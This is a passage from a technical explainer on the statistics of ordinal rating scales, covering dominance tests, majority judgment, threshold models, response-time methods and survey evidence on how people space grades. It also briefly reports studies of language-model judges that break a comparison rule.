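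Schröder and Yitzhaki (2017), in *Revisiting the evidence for cardinal treatment of ordinal variables*, studied the problem for surveys of happiness. Their version of the rule required dominance in the happiness that people actually feel, which nobody can observe. Kaiser and Vendrik (2020), in *How Threatening Are Transformations of Happiness Scales to Subjective Wellbeing Research?*, point out that dominance in the recorded answers is enough if only the codes change. (Averages of the underlying quantity could still reverse if people who give the same answer are typically happier in one group than in the other.)

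Crossings are common. In the 2015 working-paper version, Schröder and Yitzhaki compared the mathematics scores of 34 countries in PISA, an international test of school pupils, and found that the distributions crossed in 273 of 561 pairs. When they compared men and women in Germany on satisfaction with seven areas of life over six years, the distributions crossed in 41 of 42 cases. Similar distributions can easily cross by chance, and a scale with more grades has more cuts where this can happen. If separate groups of a hundred raters had graded A and B, the ten-point differences in the table would have standard errors of 6 or 7 points, so even the crossing between A and B could be due to sampling error.

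The condition is easier to meet if each step is known to be smaller than the one below it, which with three grades means that t is above 1/2. It is then enough for A that the running total of its leads, added from the lowest cut upwards, is never negative and is positive at least once. This is a form of *second-order* stochastic dominance. For A against B, the running total is 10 points after the first cut and 0 after the second, so A leads.

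### Regression coefficients

Analysts often want to know how grades vary with some feature of the items, such as length, when other features are held constant. They code the grades as numbers and fit a linear regression, in which the coefficient on length is the change in the average code for each extra unit of length. Kaiser and Vendrik found when a different coding can change the sign of such a coefficient. For each cut, replace the grade with 1 if it is above the cut and 0 otherwise, and run the same regression on these ones and zeros. If β_k is the resulting coefficient for cut k, the coefficient for the coded grades is

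$$\beta=\sum_{k=1}^{K-1}(v_{k+1}-v_k)\,\beta_k.$$

Every increasing coding gives β the same sign if and only if all the β_k have the same sign. The dominance rule is the special case in which the only explanatory variable records which of two items a rater graded, since β_k is then the difference between the two items' shares of grades above cut k. Kaiser and Lepinteur (2026) use this formula in *Measuring the Unmeasurable?* to search for codings that overturn published findings on wellbeing. If any coding is allowed, they can reverse the signs of about 60 per cent of those findings.

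Schröder and Yitzhaki had already found a test for regressions with a single explanatory variable. When that variable is length, the test amounts to sorting the responses from lowest grade to highest and keeping a running total of the average length minus each response's length. If the total is positive at one cut and negative at another, some codings give a positive coefficient and others a negative one. The running total at each cut is proportional to β_k, so the two tests agree when there is one variable.

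Schröder and Yitzhaki applied their test to life satisfaction grades, from 0 to 10, given by West German workers from 1992 to 1997. With the usual codes, satisfaction rose with household income and fell slightly with the number of children. Among the most satisfied workers, however, higher satisfaction went with lower income. When Schröder and Yitzhaki made the steps at the bottom of the scale smaller relative to those at the top, satisfaction instead fell with income and rose with the number of children.

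A reversal in sign may matter less than it seems. Kaiser and Vendrik examine happiness and economic growth in the United States from 1973 to 2006, using a survey in which people called themselves not too happy, pretty happy or very happy. As income per head grew, the share of very happy people fell by 5.4 percentage points for each unit increase in the logarithm of income, and the share of not too happy people fell by 2.5. Average happiness therefore fell if the steps between answers are equal. It rose if the lower step is more than 2.11 times as large as the upper one, which puts pretty happy at least 68 per cent of the way up the scale.

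But no coding makes the rise statistically significant, even one that gives pretty happy and very happy the same value. The fall is not significant with equal steps, and becomes significant at the 5 per cent level only if the upper step is about 3.4 times the lower one. The sign depends on the spacing, but most codings give no clear effect in either direction.

The opposite can also happen, where the signs are secure but the trade-off is not. Suppose that an extra citation raises the share of responses graded fair or better by 4 percentage points and the share graded good by 2, while an extra hundred words lowers them by 1 and 2 points. Citations then help and length hurts under any coding of the grades. But one citation offsets about 400 words if nearly all the distance from poor to good lies between poor and fair, and only about 100 words if nearly all of it lies between fair and good.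 Kaiser and Vendrik proved that such a ratio always lies between the smallest and largest of the ratios at the separate cuts. Kaiser and Lepinteur add the omitted condition that the sign of the coefficient in the denominator must not be reversible.

### The median and majority judgment

When two distributions cross, a statistic that depends only on the order of the grades can still rank the items. One such statistic is the median grade, which is the same label under every increasing coding, as with the sparkling wines.

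Balinski and Laraki, in *Majority Judgment*, based a method of voting and judging on this fact. Raters grade every candidate in a *common language*, a short list of grades that means the same to everyone who uses it, and the method ranks candidates by their median grades. In 2015 six judges at a Paris university used it to rank applicants for doctoral fellowships, with grades from excellent to insufficient. The name *majority judgment* refers to the majorities that support the median. Response A's median is fair, the only grade for which a majority of raters think the response is at least that good (80 per cent) and a majority think it is at most that good (70 per cent).

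B's median is also fair, so the method breaks the tie by comparing the grades around the median. It orders each response's grades from best to worst, takes a small band around the middle, and widens it by the same amount on each side. At first, both bands contain only fair grades. When they extend just over 10 percentage points each way, B's band includes some good grades at the top and is still fair at the bottom, while A's is still entirely fair. B therefore has better central grades and ranks first.

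For large panels, a quicker calculation can compare items with the same median. Let p be the percentage of raters who grade an item above its median and q the percentage who grade it below. If the largest number among all the items' p and q values is a p, its item wins, and if it is a q, its item loses. A has p = 30 and q = 20, and B has p = 40 and q = 30. The largest is B's p of 40, so B wins.

Other tie-breaks also use only the order of the grades, but they can give different results. *Tie-breaking the Highest Median* compares several. Typical judgment uses p − q, which is 10 for both responses, so they remain tied. Usual judgment divides that difference by the share of median grades and favours B, by 10/30 to 10/50. Central judgment ranks by the ratio of p to q and favours A, because 30/20 is more than 40/30. These rules don't require a value for fair, but someone has to choose a rule,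 and for A and B that choice determines the winner, as the value of t did.

The need for a shared meaning is also a restriction. *The strange "Majority Judgment"* (Laslier, 2018) calls the assumption that all voters understand the labels alike dubious and unverifiable. Averages rely on this assumption too, as does the dominance rule, since an item can dominate another merely because its raters were more lenient.

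### Whether ignoring distance is a fault

Laslier's main objection would apply even if everyone understood the grades the same way. He imagines 101 voters grading two candidates, X and Y.

| Voters | Grade for X | Grade for Y |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | Excellent | Quite good |
| 50 | Mediocre | To be rejected |
| 1 | Mediocre | Acceptable |

X's median grade is mediocre and Y's is acceptable, so Y wins even though 100 of the 101 voters prefer X. Laslier argues that grades lead voters to expect the strength of their opinions to count, but that the median does not reflect it. If half of the voters raised X from excellent to an even higher grade, Y would still win.

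One reply comes from Balinski and Laraki's case against averages, where they argue that ordinary grading scales are rarely interval scales. Diving judges give marks in half points up to 10, but a diver finds it much harder to go from 9 to 9½ than from 4½ to 5. Denmark's schools try to make the numerical differences meaningful by using the numbers 12, 10, 7, 4, 2 and 0 for their six grades. If nobody has measured how far excellent is above quite good, a voting rule cannot be faulted for leaving that distance out. Balinski and Laraki add that averages reward exaggeration, because any rater who has not already given the top grade can raise the average by giving it. Under majority judgment, a rater who already grades an item above its median cannot raise the median by giving a higher grade.

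The reply works against anyone who claims that equally spaced codes give the right answer, but it is a much weaker defence of choosing Y. Y leads X at only one cut, where 51 voters grade Y acceptable or better and 50 grade X that high. By the formula for the lead, Y has the higher average only if the step from mediocre to acceptable is more than fifty times as large as the steps from "to be rejected" to mediocre and from quite good to excellent combined. We can rule that out without measuring the grades. Not knowing the exact distances is a good reason to distrust a close result such as A against B, but almost everyone knows the distances roughly, and the median makes no use of that knowledge either.

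Another example from Laslier shows that adding raters to a panel can make a restaurant lose under the median even though the new raters prefer it. Nine friends grade two restaurants, and the first wins with a median of quite good against acceptable. Two more friends arrive, and both grade the first restaurant excellent and the second very good. The first restaurant's median is still quite good, but the second's rises to good, so the second now wins. This cannot happen with an average under any increasing coding, since each new rater who grades the first restaurant higher adds to its total lead.

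### Ranking only where the allowed codings agree

A more cautious approach is to state which codings are reasonable and rank two items only if all those codings give the same order. Suppose we are confident that t, the value of fair, is between 0.55 and 0.7. A's lead over B, which is 0.2t − 0.1, is then between 0.01 and 0.04, so A ranks first. If we can say only that t is between 0.4 and 0.6, the lead could be anything from −0.02 to 0.02, so we should leave A and B unranked relative to each other, though C still ranks above both.

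In *When Rubrics Do Not Decide*, Pan, Xia and colleagues (2026) extend this approach to rubrics, or lists of criteria for judging a response, that don't specify how much each criterion counts. In their example, two answers explain how to get to a campus. The first names two ways to travel and mentions the cost, while the second is short and recommends a single option. If the two criteria the first answer meets have weights of 0.35 each and the two the second meets have weights of 0.15 each, the first wins by 0.70 to 0.30. Swapping the weights reverses the result. Pan and colleagues therefore calculate one answer's smallest and largest lead over the other across all allowed weightings, and name a winner only if both leads have the same sign.

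Pan and colleagues vary the weights and keep the coding of each criterion fixed, but the same mathematics applies to spacing. In the formula for one item's lead over another, the steps between grades replace the weights, and the differences in share at the cuts replace the differences between responses on each criterion. Linear programming can bound the lead from a rater's judgments about the steps, just as it can bound the value of each grade. They also prove that narrowing the set of allowed weightings can settle more pairs but never reverses a winner already named. The same is true of spacing, so an analyst can start with no assumptions, rank the pairs in which one item dominates, and then add assumptions about the steps one at a time to see which further pairs each one settles.

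Comparisons of this kind leave some pairs unranked, and judges under pressure to name a winner tend to rank them anyway without saying so. Pan and colleagues gave language models exact results for pairs of responses on five pass-or-fail criteria. The instructions allowed a winner only if one response was at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one. Six models with publicly available weights, running without extended reasoning, handled every clear case correctly. But when each response was better on some criterion, they still named a winner in between 9 and 81 per cent of 1,345 pairs. In 577 cases a model chose the same response after the two had swapped places, and that response always won on more criteria, although the instructions had forbidden counting criteria. Counting criteria gives them all equal weight, just as coding grades as 1, 2 and 3 spaces them equally.

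Models that reasoned before answering broke the rule only twice in 9,720 judgments, but reasoning helps only if there is a rule to follow. GPT-6.1-sol, a reasoning model, judged 400 conflicts in which the rubric left the trade-offs open and it saw the responses themselves. In 29.8 per cent of them, it named a winner without stating the assumption it needed.

Pan and colleagues also tested the approach on people's own scores, using a dataset called HUMAINE. Adding partial assumptions about the weights settled another 2.5 per cent of all pairs. Where the raters had expressed a preference, the method's winner was not the one they preferred in 3.9 per cent of the newly settled pairs, compared with 0.9 per cent of the pairs in which one response was at least as good on every criterion. That error rate is still low, and an analyst who needs more complete rankings might reasonably accept it.

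A much larger problem appeared in MultiPref, another dataset, when a rater's preferences were compared with other people's scores. When a rater scored one response at least as high as the other on every criterion, and higher on at least one, that rater preferred it overall in all but 0.6 per cent of 2,707 comparisons. When Pan and colleagues replaced the rater's scores with the average of other raters' scores, disagreement rose to 28.8 per cent. It rose by about as much when they used a single other rater's scores. A ranking that holds under every weighting or spacing can therefore still be wrong for a particular person if it is based on other people's grades.

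## What grade frequencies reveal about merit

Dominance leaves many pairs unranked, including A and B, so analysts often turn to a model of how raters arrive at their grades. In the *threshold model*, a rater who reads an item forms a score

$$x = m + \varepsilon,$$

where m is the item's merit and ε is noise, meaning everything else that moves the score, such as the rater's taste, mood or misreadings. The rater then reports the grade whose interval contains x. With thresholds τ₁ and τ₂, a score up to τ₁ gives poor, a score between the two gives fair, and a higher score gives good. An item has one merit but many scores, and the percentages of each grade show how much of the distribution of scores lies in each interval. For now, assume that all raters share the same thresholds.

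The percentages contain no information about where scores lie inside an interval, so the analyst has to assume a shape for the noise. Let F(z) be the probability that noise of this shape, in standard units, is below z, and let s be its spread. The probability of grade k is then

$$P(\text{grade } k)=F\!\left(\frac{\tau_k-m}{s}\right)-F\!\left(\frac{\tau_{k-1}-m}{s}\right),$$

where the lowest grade has no lower limit and the highest has no upper limit. *Ordered probit* uses the normal distribution Φ for F. *Ordered logit* uses the logistic function σ from the Bradley–Terry model, which makes the log odds of a grade no higher than k equal to (τ_k − m)/s. Most applications give every item the same spread, and reward models trained on grades can use the same formula with a network supplying m.

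### Fixing the zero and the unit

Statisticians call a quantity *identified* if the exact percentages from an unlimited number of raters would determine its value. The zero and unit of merit are not identified. Adding 5 to every merit and threshold changes none of the probabilities, and neither does doubling every merit, threshold and spread. Analysts therefore set both by convention, a choice they call a *normalisation*.

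One convention sets τ₁ to 0 and τ₂ to 1. Raters graded A poor in 20 per cent of cases, and a fifth of a normal distribution lies more than 0.842 spreads below its mean, so A's mean is 0.842 spreads above τ₁. They graded A poor or fair in 70 per cent of cases, so τ₂ is 0.524 spreads above the mean. The distance between the thresholds is therefore 1.366 spreads. It is also 1, so A's spread is 1/1.366, or 0.732, and its mean is 0.842 × 0.732, or 0.616. The same steps give B a mean of 0.674 and a spread of 1.286. The table shows this fit under three conventions.

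| Convention | Thresholds | A: merit and spread | B: merit and spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thresholds at 0 and 1 | 0 and 1 | 0.616 and 0.732 | 0.674 and 1.286 |
| A has merit 0 and spread 1 | −0.842 and 0.524 | 0 and 1 | 0.079 and 1.756 |
| Thresholds at 1.5 and 2.5 | 1.5 and 2.5 | 2.116 and 0.732 | 2.174 and 1.286 |

All three rows predict the same percentages, and B leads in each. The last row follows *Identification and Scaling of Latent Variables in Ordinal Factor Analysis* (Merkle, Winter and Fitzsimmons, 2025), which proposes putting the outer thresholds at 1.5 and K − 0.5 when there are K grades. Merit is then on roughly the same scale as the usual codes 1 to K, which makes the results easier to read. With five grades, the two inner thresholds can still be unevenly spaced. With three grades there are no inner thresholds, so the positions 1.5 and 2.5 provide no evidence of how raters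 space the grades.

The shape of the noise, by contrast, can affect the conclusions. Switching from normal to logistic noise changes little here, giving means of 0.621 and 0.676. But both shapes are symmetric with a single peak, and skewed noise can reverse the order of the means.

### Two, three and four grades

If raters can give only two grades, the model cannot separate merit from spread. If they had marked each response only as acceptable or not, with fair and good both counting as acceptable, 80 per cent would have accepted A and 70 per cent B. With the threshold at 0, these figures fix only the ratio m/s, which is 0.842 for A and 0.524 for B. If the spreads are equal, A has more merit. With the spreads from the three-grade fit, B has more merit and is accepted less often only because it divides opinion more.

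A third grade supplies a second percentage for each item, which is just enough to find both m and s. The model can then reproduce any three percentages exactly, as long as none is zero, so a perfect fit is no evidence that the noise is normal. The fitted mean can also be absurd. *The sad truth about happiness scales* (Bond and Lang, 2019) studies how far such models can rank groups of people by happiness, and an earlier draft gives an extreme example. In one group, 55 per cent are not too happy and 45 per cent are very happy. In the other, 55 per cent are not too happy and 45 per cent are pretty happy, the middle grade. The first group looks happier, but a normal distribution can leave the middle interval empty only if its spread is infinite. Because more than half of the first group is below the lower threshold, its fitted mean goes to minus infinity, while the second group's is close to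 the lower threshold.

With four grades, the model can be tested. Suppose raters could also grade a response excellent, and A's 30 per cent good grades split into 20 per cent good and 10 per cent excellent. Fitting the model to A's grades puts the third threshold at 1.55. If B has the same thresholds, about 25 per cent of its grades should be excellent. If only 10 per cent are, fitting the model to B's grades puts the third threshold at 2.32, so at least one of the model's assumptions is wrong. For N items and K grades, there are (N − 1)(K − 3) such checks.

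Bond and Lang ran this test wherever their surveys offered at least four answers, and rejected common thresholds every time. In one survey, people with disabilities seemed to need much less satisfaction with life than others to choose the top answers. But a rejection can also mean that the assumed shape of the noise is wrong, and passing the test doesn't confirm that shape.

### Reversing the ranking

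Bond and Lang's main argument grants that everyone uses the same thresholds and that a normal distribution fits both groups. Even then, the order of the means can depend on an arbitrary choice of scale. To see this with A and B, replace every score x by

$$-e^{-cx}, \quad c>0.$$

This function is increasing, so every rater still ranks the items in the same order. If we transform the thresholds too, every grade stays the same. The function stretches differences between low scores and compresses differences between high ones, which hurts an item with widely spread scores. For normal scores with mean m and spread s, the new mean is

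$$-\exp\!\left(-cm+\tfrac12c^2s^2\right).$$

A therefore has the higher mean when

$$c>\frac{2(m_B-m_A)}{s_B^2-s_A^2}=\frac{2\times0.058}{1.117}\approx0.10.$$

This transformation is mild. When c is 0.10, a small improvement at the upper threshold is worth about 10 per cent less than the same improvement at the lower one. Bond and Lang compare their transformations with the skewness of incomes in the United States. c would have to be about 1, ten times as large, for B's scores to be that skewed in the opposite direction.

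The original and transformed models predict the same percentages of each grade, so adding more raters could not distinguish the two models. Pairwise comparisons would not help either, because if scores for the two responses are independent, a random score for B is higher than a random score for A 51.6 per cent of the time in both models.

The order of A and B already depended on the value of fair, but the argument also applies to C, which beats A at both cuts and is never behind B. C's percentages of 10, 50 and 40 give a mean of 0.835 and a spread of 0.652. B's scores are more spread out, so replacing x by $e^{cx}$, which stretches the high scores instead, puts B ahead of C once c exceeds 0.26. C's dominance in the grades doesn't prevent this, because scores within a grade can differ.

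Putting A ahead of C takes a much more extreme transformation, with c at about 3.9, because the two have similar spreads. In the draft, Bond and Lang describe values of c up to 2 as plausible and values above 3 as quite implausible. A ranking that only an extreme transformation can reverse deserves more confidence than one that a mild one can reverse, even though neither ranking is identified.

The effects on published results can be large. When Bond and Lang ranked 57 countries by happiness using normal distributions, Mexico came first and Ghana fourth. Stretching low levels of happiness, with c at 2, moved Ghana to 55th and Mexico to 20th. Stretching high levels by the same amount put Ghana first.

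The argument applies only to means. Several scales fit the grades equally well, and they can put the means in different orders. This doesn't prove that the scales are equally reasonable or that merit has no magnitudes. Medians keep their order, so in the fitted model B's median score stays above A's for every c. But both medians are in the fair interval, so we can tell which is higher only by assuming normal noise.

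Differences within grades may matter little in practice. Kaiser and Lepinteur asked people about their life satisfaction on both a discrete and a continuous scale, and the two sets of answers gave nearly identical regression coefficients. However, continuous answers are still self-reports, and they might stretch some parts of the underlying scale.

### Assumptions that would restore the ranking

If two items have equal spreads, their fitted distributions are the same curve shifted sideways, so the one further to the right has the higher mean under every increasing transformation. A and B don't satisfy this condition, since half of A's grades were fair and only 30 per cent of B's were. With separate groups of a hundred raters, a test would reject equal spreads at the 1 per cent level. Bond and Lang rightly stress that the spreads must be exactly equal, which a test can fail to reject but never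 confirm. Near-equality is still useful because the closer the spreads are, the larger the c needed to reverse the order, as with C and A.

We could conclude more if we knew the distribution of noise on the merit scale. If we had good reason to think that this noise is normal, we could reject −exp(−cx), because it makes the noise skewed. Merit would then be on an interval scale, and we could say that C's lead over A is 3.8 times as large as B's. People usually expect noise to be normal because they take it to be the sum of many small influences. But if those influences multiply instead, the noise is normal only after taking logarithms, and we cannot tell from grades alone whether they add or multiply.

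Another method is to vary something that shifts scores by known amounts. An experimenter could plant increasing numbers of errors in a response and record how the grades change. If every error lowered the score by the same amount, the score distribution would move past a grade threshold in equal steps, and the changing grade frequencies would trace out its shape. Bond and Lang point out that such methods need a variable that is unrelated to the unmeasured influences and has a very large effect. They add that fixing the form of its effect amounts to choosing a scale. Here, assuming that every error lowers the score equally is a judgment about equal steps in merit, the kind of judgment the experimenter was hoping to avoid.

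It may be enough to know which end of the scale c stretches and that c is not tiny, without knowing its exact value. Bond and Lang suggest that unhappiness varies more than happiness, which gives distributions of happiness a long lower tail. If low scores for chatbot responses are similarly stretched, C stays ahead of B for every value of c, and A is ahead of B whenever c is above 0.10.

### Noise as the unit of merit

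In 1927 the psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed measuring the distance between two items by how often people confuse their order. If scores for items i and j are normal and independent, the probability that i comes out ahead is

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{m_i-m_j}{\sqrt{s_i^2+s_j^2}}\right).$$

If every item has the same spread, we can use that spread as the unit. A lead of about 0.95 units then means the better item wins three out of four comparisons. The Bradley–Terry model uses the same idea with a logistic curve.

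This unit is convenient because we can calculate it from choices alone. But it is a unit of merit only if one unit of noise represents the same amount of merit for every item and at every level. The fits for A and B contradict this, since the distance between the two thresholds is 1.37 units when measured in A's noise but 0.78 in B's.

The noise could also grow with merit. If it is always a tenth of an item's merit, raters confuse items with merits of 10 and 11 about as often as items with merits of 100 and 110. Pairs that are confused equally often then have equal ratios of merit, so Thurstone's method would give a scale that follows the logarithm of merit. The same ambiguity arises when a rater compares steps.

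Noise also depends on the task. Training that halved the raters' noise would double every distance in Thurstone's units, though the responses being compared stayed the same. A comparison can also be easy when the difference in merit is small, as with a corrected comma. In an example from the psychologist Amos Tversky, almost everyone prefers a trip to Paris plus one dollar to the same trip without the dollar, but people are much less consistent in choosing between Paris and Rome. If we read these frequencies as distances, the dollar would be worth more than the difference between the two cities. Treating agreement as a measure of merit therefore assumes that the comparisons are about equally difficult in every other respect.

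### How long raters take

Liu and Netzer (2023), in *Happy Times*, look for the missing information in how long people take to answer. They assume that people decide faster when their score is further from a threshold. Someone who thinks a response is excellent would therefore call it good faster than someone who thinks it is barely good. Answer times could then show where scores lie within a grade.

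Suppose there are only two grades, poor and good, with a threshold τ, and a rater with score x takes time g(|x − τ|) to answer, where g is decreasing but otherwise unknown. The raters who call an item good within five seconds are those whose scores are at least some distance above τ. We don't know this distance, but it is the same for every item if g is. So if more raters call D good within five seconds than call E good, more of D's scores are above that point. D's scores dominate E's if, at every time, at least as many raters have called D good as have called E good, and no more have called D poor than have called E poor. D then has at least as high a mean on any increasing scale. Without response times, this conclusion would require every rater to call D good and E poor.

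To test the assumption, Liu and Netzer surveyed about 8,000 people online about happiness, trust, attitudes to risk and similar subjects. After each answer, they asked a second question to get more detail, for example whether a "rather happy" person was very or moderately happy. People who chose the more extreme option had answered the first question faster on average in all 28 comparisons, and 25 of the differences were significant at the 1 per cent level. This is good evidence for the direction of the effect, but it doesn't determine the shape of g.

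The response-time method fails for middle grades because a slow answer of "fair" could come from a score near either end of the fair interval. Detecting that C dominates B would require C's poor and fair grades together (60 per cent) to be no more common than B's poor grades (30 per cent), and response times cannot change those figures. In the version of the survey with three answers, Liu and Netzer could not establish any difference between groups. They suggest that two answers with response times may be better than several answers without them. Researchers could also ask people who choose the middle answer which side they lean towards, but Liu and Netzer could not confirm that the timing effect holds for such follow-up questions.

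*Time is Knowledge* (Benkert, Liu and Netzer, 2024) works out in general what timing can reveal when there are two answers. The analyst picks any permitted function g and uses it to convert each answer and its time into a score. The resulting distribution may be wrong, but every other permitted g would give a stretched version of it. Any property that all these versions share must therefore hold for the true scores. Stronger conclusions require stronger assumptions about g.

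| Conclusion about two items | Assumption about how distance affects speed |
|---|---|
| One item's scores dominate the other's | The effect is the same for both items |
| One item has the higher mean, by a test that is sufficient but not necessary | The effect is the same for both items and both answers |
| Which mean is higher in every case, and how far each is from the threshold relative to the other | The exact shape of the effect is known, apart from the unit of merit |

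The second row already assumes something about the scale. If scores equally far above and below the threshold have equal response times on one scale, that symmetry is lost when −exp(−cx) stretches the lower side, so someone who believed the transformed scale was the right one would have no reason to expect it. The third row assumes even more, because getting an interval scale of merit from response times requires already knowing how distance translates into time. Response times can support a ranking even if they don't determine how far apart the grades are.

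Benkert and colleagues used the method to test whether extra income adds less to happiness as people get richer, which depends on the relative size of two steps. They compared people on middle incomes with various mixtures of people on low and high incomes. The data were consistent with higher mean happiness in the middle group, with p-values of at least 0.93, and the tests clearly rejected the opposite hypothesis. The data were also consistent with dominance, which would make the result hold on every increasing scale, but some p-values were as low as 0.19. High p-values mean only that the data don't contradict these hypotheses, not that the hypotheses are true.

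Two other applications compare predictions with later or separate answers. In one, about 600 people said whether they would be vaccinated against COVID-19. One group saw "yes" preselected on the screen, another saw "no", and a third saw neither. Using only the response times and answers from the first two groups, Benkert and colleagues predicted that 33.8 per cent of the third group would refuse. The actual figure was 33.5 per cent, but with roughly 200 people per group, that figure has a standard error of about 3 percentage points, so such a close match was partly luck.

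The other test is more convincing. Subjects judged whether it is permissible to push a man in front of a trolley to save five people, and then whether it is permissible to divert the trolley so that it kills one person instead. Someone who is slow to say no to pushing should be near the threshold and so more likely to say yes to diverting. Benkert and colleagues used the first answers and response times to predict which of two groups, such as women and men, would change their answers more. They could make a prediction for eight of nine pairs, and all eight were correct.

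These methods can give wrong answers if speed depends on something other than the score. Some raters are simply faster than others, and both papers correct for this by comparing each person's time with their time on other questions. Benkert and colleagues warn that this cannot correct for a question that confuses one group more than another. Difficulty also affects speed. People choose quickly between Paris and Paris plus a dollar, though the two are worth almost the same, because the choice is simple. A person who notices that a question is hard may also decide in advance how much effort to spend on it, and then response times no longer fall steadily with distance.

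When raters grade text, differences in length can bias the test for means. Suppose two responses have identical score distributions, 70 per cent of raters call each one good, and for each response good and poor verdicts are equally quick. If one response takes twice as long to read, the shorter one will have a larger lead of good over poor verdicts at every time before the last raters finish. The test would then favour the shorter response, although the two are equally good. Correcting for each rater's usual speed would not remove this error, because the delay comes from the response.

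## Evidence on how people space the grades

Grade frequencies don't determine the spacing between grades, so some researchers compare people's ratings with something measurable or ask people how far apart the answers on a scale are. Most of this work concerns surveys in which people rate their life satisfaction from 0 to 10, and it is less clear what it implies for labels such as fair and good.

### Why people might use a scale evenly

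Economists had long found that reported happiness rises with income but flattens out among the rich. They took this to mean that an extra dollar adds less to a rich person's happiness. Oswald (2008), in *On the Curvature of the Reporting Function*, objected that the flattening could come from how people use the scale. If each further point on the scale takes a larger gain in happiness than the last, reported happiness will flatten even if actual happiness rises steadily with income.

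Oswald used the term *reporting function* for the rule by which people convert a real quantity into an answer, and studied its shape using height, which can be measured. People marked how tall they were for their sex on a line from "very short" to "very tall". Plant (2024), in *A Happy Probability About Happiness (and Other) Scales*, reports that the marks correlated at 0.8 with measured height and that the relationship was effectively linear. Height is a favourable case, though, because most people know theirs in centimetres or inches and can copy the even spacing of those units.

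Plant offers a reason to expect even spacing for feelings too. Survey respondents usually want the researcher to understand them, but they cannot agree with anyone beforehand on how to use the scale. They therefore do best to choose the interpretation that others are most likely to choose, much as two strangers who must meet in New York without communicating might both go to Grand Central Station at noon. Plant thinks the obvious choice is equal steps between the realistic extremes. Someone who used unequal steps could not expect a reader to guess which steps were larger, or by how much.

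As Plant acknowledges, this shows what it would be rational to do but doesn't prove that people do it. The argument also works better for numbers than for words. People learn from rulers and thermometers that 6 to 7 is as far as 2 to 3, but they learn no such habit for "fair" and "good". An existing habit can also favour uneven steps, as when teachers keep the top mark for exceptional work. A new teacher who wants colleagues to understand a grade should then space the grades unevenly too.

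### A measure of unevenness

Kaiser and Lepinteur measure how far a spacing departs from equal steps. Take the gaps between neighbouring grades as shares of the whole range, so that they add up to 1, and compare their standard deviation with the largest it could be:

$$\text{unevenness}=\frac{\text{SD of the gaps}}{\text{largest possible SD}},\qquad \text{largest possible SD}=\frac{\sqrt{K-2}}{K-1},$$

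where K is the number of grades. The measure is 0 when all the gaps are equal and 1 when a single gap takes up the whole range.

The rater who put three, two and one blank cards between four grades gave them gaps of 4/9, 3/9 and 2/9. The standard deviation of these gaps is 0.091. Dividing it by the largest possible value, 0.471, gives an unevenness of 0.19. With three grades, unevenness is |2t − 1|, where t is the value of fair when poor is 0 and good is 1. An unevenness of up to 0.2 then means fair lies between 0.4 and 0.6.

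The measure gives a wide step the same weight wherever it falls, so a scale with a wide top step can count as equally uneven as one with a wide bottom step. Kaiser and Lepinteur chose this because they had no prior evidence about where the wide steps are.

### Asking people about their own scales

In April 2026 Kaiser and Lepinteur surveyed 1,127 people online, 578 in the United States and 549 in the United Kingdom. After rating their life satisfaction from 0 to 10, participants saw a line with 0 and 10 fixed at its ends and a slider for each answer in between. They moved the sliders until the gaps matched how they had understood the scale. Before doing this, they had to show that they could make one gap larger than another. The sliders started in random positions, and participants had to spend at least a minute on the task.

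The average unevenness among the 883 people who passed the checks was 0.174, after a correction for those who left sliders near their starting positions. This average counts people as perfectly even if they came close to equal gaps and confirmed that they had meant the gaps to be equal. About 36 per cent of participants said they wanted equal gaps, roughly another third had an unevenness below 0.2, and very few were above 0.5. Education, age, income and other background characteristics explained less than 6 per cent of the variation.

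Kaiser and Lepinteur compared this result with three other methods. In the first, they told a random group to treat the scale as evenly spaced, gave another group no such instruction, and matched the two groups' answers by rank. If an answer of 7 in the group without the instruction has the same rank as 7.3 in the other group, then 7 belongs at 7.3 on an even scale. The second method, from a master's thesis by Correa Mackliff, is to ask people how large each gap is, one at a time. The third extends Oswald's idea. People rate their height or weight from 0 to 10 and then report the actual figure, and the differences between the average figures at neighboring ratings give the gaps.

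| Method | Participants | Unevenness (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Sliders | 883 | 0.174 (0.161–0.187) |
| Instruction to space evenly | 584 | 0.119 (0.084–0.153) |
| Size of each gap in turn | 508 | 0.124 (0.116–0.132) |
| Height, 2024 survey | 1,147 | 0.137 (0.101–0.179) |
| Height, 2026 survey | 976 | 0.140 (0.103–0.188) |
| Weight, 2024 survey | 1,147 | 0.171 (0.115–0.233) |
| Weight, 2026 survey | 976 | 0.235 (0.180–0.294) |

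Kaiser and Lepinteur call these departures mild, but the measure can make a spacing look more even than it is. Sliders left in their random starting positions would score only about 0.3. On a scale from 0 to 10, an unevenness of 0.174 means the gaps typically differ from the average gap by about 50%.

The figures may also be too high. The measure cannot be negative, so careless slider placements and small samples push it up even when people mean their gaps to be equal. Every interval excludes zero, but for the same reason this is weak evidence against even spacing.

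When analysts average the grades of many raters, individual differences in spacing tend to cancel, so the main question is whether raters share the same uneven scale. Results on this differ by method. In the slider task, the average position of every answer was within 0.2 points of its number, though random starting positions would also average out to nearly even ones. When Correa Mackliff asked about one gap at a time, the average gap grew steadily from 0.72 points at the bottom of the scale to 1.44 at the top, which puts an answer of 5 at about 4. If that pattern is real, averaging over more respondents will not remove it.

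### What plausible spacings do to published results

Kaiser and Lepinteur treat an unevenness of 0.15 to 0.20 as plausible and ask which published findings could be reversed within that limit. They reproduced 28,522 regression coefficients from 73 papers on wellbeing, which leading economics journals published between 2010 and 2025. A reversal requires the coefficients β_k at the separate cuts to differ in sign. When they do, the smallest unevenness that brings the overall coefficient to zero is

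$$\frac{|\text{mean of the }\beta_k|}{\sqrt{K-2}\;\times\;\text{SD of the }\beta_k},$$

provided that the spacing this requires has no negative steps. A result is therefore harder to reverse when the effect is large and similar at every cut. For example, average happiness in the United States fell as incomes grew unless "pretty happy" is at least 68 per cent of the way up a three-answer scale. That is an unevenness of 0.36, well outside the plausible range.

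In the June 2026 version, about 25 per cent of the coefficients change sign under some plausible spacing, compared with about 60 per cent when any spacing is allowed. The calculation uses the spacing most damaging to each coefficient, and 81 per cent of the coefficients belong to control variables that the papers never printed, so the result doesn't mean that a quarter of the literature is wrong.

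Kaiser and Lepinteur call plausible reversals "virtually non-existent" among the estimates that papers discuss and that are significant at the 5 per cent level, but their list of main findings from 27 papers contains some. Of the 87 findings significant at that level, 29 can be reversed by some spacing, and nine of these by one with an unevenness below 0.20. One study's finding that better-educated people are more satisfied reverses at an unevenness of only 0.049. About nine in ten of the significant findings keep their sign under every plausible spacing.

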